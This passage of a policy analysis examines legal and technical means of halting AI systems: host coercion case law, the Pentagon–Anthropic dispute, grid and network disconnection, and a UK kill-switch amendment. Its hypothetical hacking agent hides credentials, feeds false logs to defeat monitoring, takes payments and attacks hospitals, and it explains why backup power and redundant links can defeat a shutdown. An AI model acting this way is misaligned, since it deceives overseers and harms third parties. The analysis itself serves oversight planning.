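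Officials probably could not have ordered Amazon to remove WikiLeaks. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that such an order would defy the Pentagon Papers ruling, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler described the removal as part of a new kind of attack, in which pressure on a site's suppliers achieves results that the law would not permit.

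The cut-off did little to stop publication. WikiLeaks returned to a Swedish host, Bahnhof, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon boots WikiLeaks from its computers* (2010). On December 3 the American company EveryDNS stopped directing visitors to wikileaks.org, and several hours later the site announced a Swiss address, as DW's *WikiLeaks' online dance* (2010) reported. WikiLeaks then asked supporters to copy the whole site. There were 208 copies within hours, according to iTnews' *Wikileaks attempts "mass mirror"*, and 355 by that Sunday. WikiLeaks also spread the job of directing visitors among 11 companies in eight countries, eWeek found, so that no single company could make the address unreachable again. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard cut WikiLeaks off too, which restricted its donations but didn't take the cables down.

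### Parler

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, took much longer to recover. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler could not remove such material fast enough. No authority had ordered Amazon to suspend Parler, and there is no public evidence that an official asked it to, though at least one member of Congress had publicly pressed Apple and Google about Parler's app.

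Parler was offline for five weeks, from early on January 11 until February 15, when it came back with a small hosting company in Los Angeles. It sued Amazon, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. On January 21 a federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that other terms allowed an immediate suspension.

WikiLeaks could move within hours because it was mostly a collection of files, which any web server can hold. Parler had to run a database for millions of users, and several of its other suppliers left at the same time as Amazon.

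People can mirror an open model's weights as easily as they mirrored the WikiLeaks cables, and an operator who needs only a few dozen chips can soon rent them elsewhere. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users would find it very hard to replace Amazon or Google at short notice, and could be offline for longer than Parler was.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may criticise a company and urge it to change its behaviour, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech they could not ban directly. The courts have worked out the difference mainly in cases about books, advertisements and insurance.

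In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but its notices reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police received its lists. One distributor, who got at least 35 notices, stopped selling the listed books, and a police officer came to check what he had done. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because the distributor had not really acted voluntarily and the publishers had received neither notice nor a hearing.

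In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an Illinois sheriff wanted to close the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising website. He had sued a similar site in 2009 and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, telling them to "cease and desist" from serving Backpage and referring to the law on money laundering. Both companies stopped within days. A federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to end his campaign, although he had no authority over the card companies and Visa said it had not felt threatened. The judges thought the timing made it obvious that the letters had led the companies to stop. They added that a court can forbid such a threat even if the recipient ignores it.

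Maria Vullo, the official in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), ran New York's financial regulator and had real power over the companies she contacted. The National Rifle Association alleged that in 2018 she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing certain violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. It noted that intermediaries often care less about a message than the speaker does, and so are less willing to anger a regulator. In 2025 an appeals court nevertheless shielded Vullo from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

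Under these rulings, a court asks whether a reasonable provider would have understood the message, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the wording and tone, the official's power over the provider, whether the provider perceived a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), an appeals court found no coercion in a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised Amazon for promoting a book about Covid-19. A lone senator had little power to punish Amazon, and her letter made no specific threat.

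WikiLeaks would probably have struggled to meet this test. Lieberman had more influence than most senators, but his staff had asked Amazon for an explanation, and he called on other hosts to act only after Amazon had acted.

The test also applies only to speech. If an official asks a cloud company to stop an agent that is breaking into hospital computer systems, the agent's owner could hardly argue that the hacking is speech. The owner of a chatbot that officials dislike for its political answers would have a much better claim, though courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

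### Proving that an official caused the cut-off

Even when officials have threatened a host over a customer, the customer still has to show that the threat made the host act. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users argued that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their request for an injunction 6–3, without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials. The platforms also had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before many of their contacts with officials. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs also had to show that such removals were likely to happen to them again because of government pressure.

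A host seldom has reason to help prove that it gave in to an official, because it would also be admitting that the reason it gave its customer was false or incomplete. When Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, the timing suggested that a call from Lieberman's staff had caused the decision, but Common Dreams thought it impossible to know. Amazon itself cited its terms of service, while InformationWeek's *Why Did Amazon Web Services Shut Down WikiLeaks?* offered a technical explanation from people who ran a cloud-monitoring system.

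The best evidence is a written message followed quickly by a change in how the host treats that one customer. Backpage had this kind of evidence. A case is much weaker if the host was already enforcing the same rule against others.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon applied pressure far more publicly, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He also wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

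Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three big cloud providers that offer Claude, also sell services to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's post meant they had to stop either offering Claude or selling to the Pentagon. If they had dropped Anthropic, the public could have lost much of its access to Claude without anyone issuing an order about the model.

The formal designation required much less. The Pentagon acted under two procurement statutes, and its letter barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), interpreted the letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic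 Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The cloud providers followed this narrower version. After its lawyers reviewed the designation, Microsoft kept Claude available to everyone except the Pentagon, and Google and Amazon also kept offering it outside defence work, as reported in The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. They had good reasons to resist, since Claude brings them a lot of business and two of them are major investors in Anthropic. Some smaller companies were more cautious. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about their association with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

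Hegseth's post closely fits the test for coercion. It was worded as a command, it came from an official who controls enormous contracts, and the implied penalty was the loss of that business. Many customers took it seriously. Under *Backpage*, a threat can be unlawful even if it fails, so the cloud providers' decision to keep Claude would not excuse the post.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied a related test for retaliation, under which the plaintiff's speech must have been a substantial motive for the government's action. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic's speech met this test. Officials had explicitly complained about the company's public statements, and they announced the measures the day after its chief executive publicly criticised their position. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity, and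 argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he wrote. Lin disagreed, pointing out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally, by quietly refusing new contracts to companies that ignored it.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that the Pentagon did not need to show malice, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It was enough that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract.

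On free speech, the majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's statements and the designation, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations failed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that this contradicts the California court. The two courts disagreed about the government's motive even though Hegseth and the president had announced their reasons on social media. A small customer with only a notice about terms of service would have far less evidence of the government's motive.

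The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Anthropic's FASCSA designation in force. Military contractors may have to report where they use Claude in Pentagon work and remove it, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. The designation affects a cloud company's own defence contracts but not the service it sells to the public. The California court's permanent injunction against Anthropic's other designation also remains in force.

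On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding a justification for it, and that developers would hesitate to build safeguards that the military might dislike. On November 18, the government opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

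The ruling may also give officials more influence over hosts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off an agency over unpaid bills would now count as a supply-chain risk. If so, a cloud company with large defence contracts might hesitate to refuse an official's request about one of its customers.

### Informal requests in an emergency

The best argument for informal requests is speed. If an agent is attacking hospitals from a rented server, a phone call to the cloud company could stop it before a prosecutor finishes applying for a court order. The company can check the official's claims against its own records, and it can refuse. US law similarly lets a provider voluntarily give customer data to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. Providers can also warn the government,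 as Amazon did when it told officials about the flaw in Fable 5.

Informal pressure makes mistakes likely because an official who only makes a call doesn't have to present evidence, and the customer gets no reasons to answer and has no one to appeal to. The host loses little by cutting off an innocent customer, so it will tend to remove too much. Amazon removed all of WikiLeaks, although John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology told PBS NewsHour that much of the site had nothing to do with the cables.

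Informal requests also work poorly against the customers a government might most want to stop. A determined operator can move to a host that doesn't care what American officials think. A company as large as Anthropic may matter too much to its hosts for them to drop it on request. In March 2026 its cloud providers kept Claude running despite Hegseth's post, whereas a binding letter in June took two Claude models offline within hours. Informal pressure works best against small customers of large American companies, who are also the least able to defend themselves.

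An informal request is therefore easiest to justify when an attack is under way and the host can verify it from its own records, and much harder to justify against a lawful model that officials merely dislike. Even in an emergency, the agency could put the request in writing, identify the specific machines, and say that the company is free to refuse. Within a few days, it could either seek a formal order or tell the company that it no longer objects to restoring the service. Once the danger had passed, the company could give the customer a copy of the request to use as evidence in any legal challenge, since Backpage could prove its case largely because the sheriff had sent a letter.

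## Cutting off a data centre's network or power

Formal orders and informal requests to a provider work only if someone there is willing and able to act. If neither the developer nor the compute provider stops a system, a government can try to cut off the network or electricity to the building where it runs. Either measure can affect everyone else in the building, and neither can be done quickly under US law.

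### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise at the end.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
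| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds passwords, keys or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised; a court order takes time |
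| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the facility from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, and one missed connection is a problem; the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses machines abroad |

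Their main example is the hacking agent that a mid-sized firm runs on leased capacity in a colocation centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual because the agent supplies false logs. Step 2 fails because nobody knows all of the agent's credentials, and step 3 fails because the developer has no control over the agent.

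Cutting the power becomes relevant if the developer can't or won't act, if the agent has turned the monitoring and credentials against their owners, or if people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures would be linked, because a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. This remains hypothetical. The evidence they cite concerns monitoring and credentials: agents in tests have shown signs of being able to evade monitoring, and agents have used credentials their operators didn't know about.

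The example deliberately involves a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were under threat. It also assumes that the agent runs on identifiable hardware and can't quickly restart elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing the hardware from the agent's internet address. But a hacking agent can send its traffic through computers it has already broken into, so the address in a hospital's records may belong to another victim. Investigators would then have to trace the connection back through several companies' logs. Even then, a colocation landlord can tell them which racks the firm rents but probably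 not what is running on them.

### Who can order a utility to cut the power?

The main obstacle to cutting a data centre's power quickly is legal, for both state and federal officials. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. The rules also weren't written for a building whose computers could endanger people thousands of miles away.

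When utilities cut off customers, it is usually for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. A utility could be sued for disconnecting a paying customer on an official's word, and its engineers can't judge whether an AI agent is out of control.

The grid operator has even less control over an individual building. PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the data centres of northern Virginia. PJM has said it lacks the authority to curtail power to data centres and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot.

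The federal government's emergency powers over electricity are mainly for preventing blackouts. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright began issuing orders that let grid operators move data centres onto their own generators when electricity is short, which leaves their computers running. In early July the grid operator PJM warned large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but it never required them to do so, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. The government issued another such order in October, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026).

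Another power is better suited to an AI emergency. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can issue orders to protect the grid without notice or a hearing. That might cover an AI agent attacking a utility's control systems, but it would be much harder to use against one attacking only hospitals.

This leaves the courts, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route if private companies don't act voluntarily. Even an emergency injunction can take hours or days, and Heatmap reports the concern that the agent could copy itself in the meantime. How much the delay matters depends largely on whether the agent has warning. The agent in the example operates for weeks, so an order that takes a day might still come in time if the court keeps it secret. If the agent can read the firm's email, officials also have to avoid telling the firm.

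*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI agents, lists six places where a stop can take effect, from the model down to the electricity supply. It found that no legal instrument in force covers the servers, the computing hardware or the power supply. General powers still apply to some of these. For example, a judge can order the seizure of a server as evidence, but nobody wrote these powers with a running AI system in mind. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave most of this gap open because it places duties on companies that offer AI systems, not on landlords or utilities. Colgan and colleagues argue more generally that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and give too little detail on how to do it.

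### Why the computers stay on

A data centre may keep running after a utility cuts its power, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators usually start within a minute or so. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, has had several events of this kind.

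In July 2024 a voltage fluctuation there caused 60 data centres, together using 1,500 megawatts, to disconnect from the grid at once, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. They stayed off the grid for several hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). In February 2025 about 40 data centres in the state switched to backup power at once, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blog MishTalk. Mike Bryson, a PJM executive, said this had not caused an emergency but asked what would happen with 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts.

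On July 22, 2026, equipment failed on a high-voltage line near Ashburn. Data centres using more than 3,000 megawatts, about 3% of the load on PJM's grid, moved to backup power, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) gives a later figure of roughly 3,800 megawatts, the largest such disconnection in PJM's history. The local utility, Dominion Energy, said it had not disconnected anyone. The data centres' own control systems had detected the disturbance and switched over automatically.

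These events were brief, and nobody was trying to turn the computers off. A substation fire in the same county in the summer of 2025 is a better guide to how long backup power can last. The data centres that the substation served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites Virginia's environmental regulator. A government that cut the grid connection would therefore also have to stop fuel deliveries, which means dealing with another company.

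Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects rules soon that would require data centres to stay connected to the grid during brief faults. These rules would make the grid more stable, but data centres would keep their generators for use in longer outages.

The utility may have almost nothing to disconnect at some new sites. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to rely mainly on their own power plants, with a combined announced capacity of about 10,600 megawatts, seven times the load that left the grid in July 2024. A government could cut off the gas supply instead, but these sites can have backup power too. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026.

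Backup power is a much smaller problem for someone inside the building. Electricity from the grid and from the generators reaches the servers through the same switches and cables, so an electrician can stop the servers in one rack by turning off its supply. Many data halls also have an emergency switch, meant for fires, that turns off everything in the room.

So the data centre operator can cut the site's power in minutes, while the utility may not manage it even in days. A court order is therefore more useful against the operator than against the utility, especially if officers can go to the site with someone who knows the electrical system. Colgan and colleagues themselves call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

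### Disconnecting a building from the network

If the aim is to stop an agent from attacking hospitals, it may be enough to cut its connection to the outside world. But data centres are built to stay connected when something fails, and a large one usually has several ways out:

- Cables from several carriers enter the building at different points, so that one accident doesn't cut them all.
- At an internet exchange, the tenants' networks can swap traffic directly with many others.
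- Private lines lead to offices, clouds and other data centres without crossing the public internet.
- Engineers often keep a mobile or satellite link for reaching the equipment when the main connection fails.

Suppose the agent's machines use two carriers, one exchange and a private line to the firm's office. If the first carrier cuts them off, routers normally redirect traffic to the second within minutes. If both carriers cut them off, the machines can still reach the networks that connect with them at the exchange. If the exchange disconnects them too, traffic can travel down the private line and out through the office's own internet connection. Officials have to identify all of these companies and get them to act at nearly the same time, or the agent may use the last open connection to copy itself elsewhere.

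It is also unclear what law they would use. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only during a war or a threat of war. Those conditions are unlikely to cover one firm's hacking agent. A court could order each carrier to act, but it would first need to know who the carriers were.

The colocation operator again has a much easier job. Tenants' cables usually meet the carriers' cables in one room, and the operator keeps records of the connections because it charges for them. A technician could unplug the firm's cables there in a few minutes without affecting other tenants, but might miss a mobile modem in the firm's rack or a cable to another tenant's machines, which could pass the traffic on.

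Disconnecting the machines from the network before turning them off allows investigators to copy the agent's memory as evidence without letting the attack continue. *The Law of Stop* warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs.

Neither measure undoes what the agent has already done. Passwords it has stolen still work, and programs it has planted on other computers keep running. The hospitals in the example would still have to clean up their own systems.

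### The other tenants

The 60 data centres that left the grid in July 2024 used an average of 25 megawatts each. An agent running on 32 H100 chips, enough for one copy of a very large open-weight model, needs about 40 kilowatts for its servers. If officials cut the power to an average one of these data centres to stop the agent, they would turn off roughly 600 times as much equipment as they needed. In a colocation centre, nearly all of that equipment would belong to other customers.

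South Korea had such a shutdown in October 2022, after a fire in the battery room of a data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul. The operator, SK C&C, cut power to the whole building so that firefighters could use water safely. Kakao, which runs the messaging app that most South Koreans use, had about 32,000 servers there. Its messaging, payment and taxi services went down, and the company needed more than five days to restore everything. Naver, the country's leading search company, also had servers in the building, but it relied on them less and recovered much faster.

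The harm from a building-wide shutdown therefore depends on which tenants have a second site, and a government is unlikely to know this in advance. A small clinic's software supplier may well not have one. The operator could warn its tenants, but in a secret operation it might not be allowed to. Officials would also find it hard to defend in court a decision to cut off a whole building if the operator could have switched off four servers instead.

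The grid can easily absorb the loss of one 25-megawatt building. Losing a whole cluster of data centres at once is harder to absorb, because power plants suddenly produce far more electricity than customers are using. When data centres went offline in July 2026, lights flickered in homes from Washington, DC to Chicago, 404 Media reported. Operators stabilised the grid within minutes and there was no widespread blackout. A government deliberately shutting down a similar number of data centres could reduce the shock by doing it in stages, but that would give the AI system more time to react.

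### Shutting down the whole internet

Some researchers have considered much more drastic measures for a system that has already spread to many countries. Vermeer (2025) examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They were a global internet shutdown, specialised AI built to fight the rogue system, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a huge area. Vermeer chose measures that one country could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice.

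Vermeer judged that a global internet shutdown would be very harmful and unlikely to work fully. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no central switch, and a government can give orders only to those under its jurisdiction.

Technical shortcuts also have limits. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would stop most people from browsing, but a program can store the numerical addresses it needs. A government could send out false routing information to misdirect traffic, but engineers in other countries would start filtering out the false information. Cutting undersea cables would disconnect continents from each other but leave the networks within each country working.

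A copy of the AI system could also keep running offline and resume its activity when the internet came back. To prevent this, people would have to find and clean every affected machine while the network was down, without their best means of coordinating the work. Meanwhile, payments, hospitals and emergency services would be failing. A partial shutdown could still help if it slowed the system's spread, but the benefit would have to be enormous to justify the damage.

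*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly simple. This is compatible with the findings of Colgan and colleagues, which mainly concern the law. If a system has spread beyond data centres, *Technical Requirements* says it is unclear whether a shutdown is feasible. It suggests more research on turning off parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons and widespread cyberattacks, all of which would also harm a great many people with no connection to the system.

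### The British proposal for data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed preparing data centres for a shutdown. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have allowed ministers to create "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems in them. Sobel worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, and eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru.

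Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds before acting to believe that an important computer system had been compromised. An AI system in a data centre would have to have caused or contributed to the compromise, with or without human direction. The compromise would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would not need a court's permission first.

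Data centres used to train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure channel for the minister's instructions, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would be a crime, and ministers could then close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

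The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If ministers closed a data centre operator's premises or systems, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the measures and award compensation. An operator that obeyed the first instruction would not have this right, and would probably have to use the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions. The text does not give the data centre's other tenants a right to be told or heard.

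Sobel argued that Britain was badly unprepared for coordinated cyberattacks, and that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* promotes the amendment as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. But the term appears only in a list of risks that ministers would have to report on every six months, so an ordinary AI hacking agent could trigger a shutdown if the danger was great enough.

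But the amendment might not have covered the agent in the American example, because it applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An agent that one firm used only for its own hacking business might meet neither condition, even while breaking into hospitals.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the proposal in the House of Lords, but the government rejected it in September 2026. One argument against the proposal is that the bill already gave ministers a general power to direct regulated companies, including large data centres, to deal with threats to national security. Ministers could use that power to have a dangerous system isolated. Another argument is that a remote shutdown channel would attract attackers, who could use it to turn off banks and hospitals.

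Despite the first argument, data centres still need to prepare, because a minister's instruction is of little use if staff don't know how to isolate one tenant. The second argument is a good reason not to let officials operate the switches remotely. Data centre staff could practise turning off individual racks, including their backup power, and confirm an instruction by phone before acting on it. The government could require these exercises without creating a new power to shut down whole buildings.

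## Models that people run on their own machines

A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home does not depend on a developer, a cloud company or a data centre. A government that can find this person can seize the computer or bring charges. It can also act earlier, against the websites that distribute models, the companies that sell chips or the developers that decide whether to publish. These earlier measures can limit how many people use a model and how well it runs, but they do not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

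### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A downloaded model can run without an internet connection, because neither the weights nor the program that runs them needs to contact the developer. The developer can withdraw the licence, which may make further use unlawful, but the model will still run.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI also sees permanence as a benefit, because businesses and researchers can build on an open model without worrying that the developer will change or retire it.

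The number of copies can be very large. Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. The download count overstates the number of people who downloaded them, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. But even if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would be a million copies to find.

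### How much memory a model needs

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mostly on memory. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and the memory they take up is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round each parameter to 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This cuts the memory needed to a quarter but usually reduces quality somewhat. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.5 GB, which a good laptop can hold. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists a much larger model, Ant Group's Ling 2.5, among the releases of February 2026. It has one trillion parameters and needs 500 GB at 4 bits, which would fit on a server with eight 80 GB accelerators (640 GB in total).

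| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 24 or 32 GB of memory |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | At least three such servers |

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives, because compressed formats also store scaling factors and developers often leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K3's published weights, for example, take up about 1,560 GB according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which works out to nearly 4.5 bits per parameter.

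A model also needs working memory, mostly for the intermediate results it keeps for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation. A 27-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token at 16 bits, needs about 0.26 MB per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens, roughly a short book, therefore adds 8.4 GB. Together with the model itself, the total is about 22 GB, which is too tight for a 24 GB laptop that also has to run its operating system but fits in 32 GB. Some newer designs need much less working memory.

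A small company can afford to self-host a trillion-parameter model, but few individuals can. A laptop with 32 GB of memory costs very roughly $2,000, while an eight-chip server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts, more than most homes could supply continuously. At the rate Hyperstack charged for running Kimi K3, renting such a server would cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, and the provider could turn it off.

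People can sometimes run a model on less hardware by keeping part of it in ordinary memory or on disk, though it then answers much more slowly. The delay may not matter to someone who leaves a program running overnight.

### One copy and a million users

A laptop can run a model fast enough for its owner but too slowly to serve the public. To produce each token with a dense 27-billion-parameter model, the laptop has to read all 13.5 GB of the model's weights from memory. If it can read 270 GB a second, it produces at most 20 tokens a second, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 50 seconds.

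Suppose a chatbot has ten million daily users, who each ask ten questions and get answers of 1,000 tokens. It must produce 100 billion tokens a day, an average of 1.16 million a second. If an eight-chip server can produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, the service needs about 230 servers on average and perhaps twice as many at busy times. That is around 3,700 chips, which would cost nearly $180,000 a day at Hyperstack's rate and use more than 4 megawatts. The server speed is an assumption, and real speeds vary a lot. But even with servers ten times faster, the operator would need hundreds of chips, which are hard to hide from a cloud company or landlord.

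Moonshot had this problem in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its supply of chips and it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. Most users of a very large model need someone else's hardware. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, as saying that nobody runs such models on their own devices, which is an exaggeration.

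Much of the use of open-weight models passes through companies that a government can give orders to. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hosted models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenRouter's figures exclude self-hosted copies, so they don't show what share of use is self-hosted. Even so, they show that an order to the main hosting companies would affect many people, most of whom would probably switch to another model rather than buy a server.

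Orders to providers can take a popular chatbot away from most of its users and still leave a small criminal hacking group with everything it needs, because the group doesn't need to serve millions of people. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did not complete the attack, but AISI estimated that one long attempt would cost $46, so trying again would cost little.

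### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the gap were years, a government could keep control of the most dangerous capabilities just by supervising a few developers.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lagged proprietary ones in general ability by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI describes this lag as similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The most recent figure, from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, is 93 days. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best open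 model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out.

The gap is wider in hacking, the area that worries governments most. In July AISI found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

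Some estimates of the gap are higher because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, suspected that Kimi K3 performed better on tests than in practice and guessed that it was about six months behind. He also pointed out that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to, so the gap in ability may not shrink even if the gap in months does.

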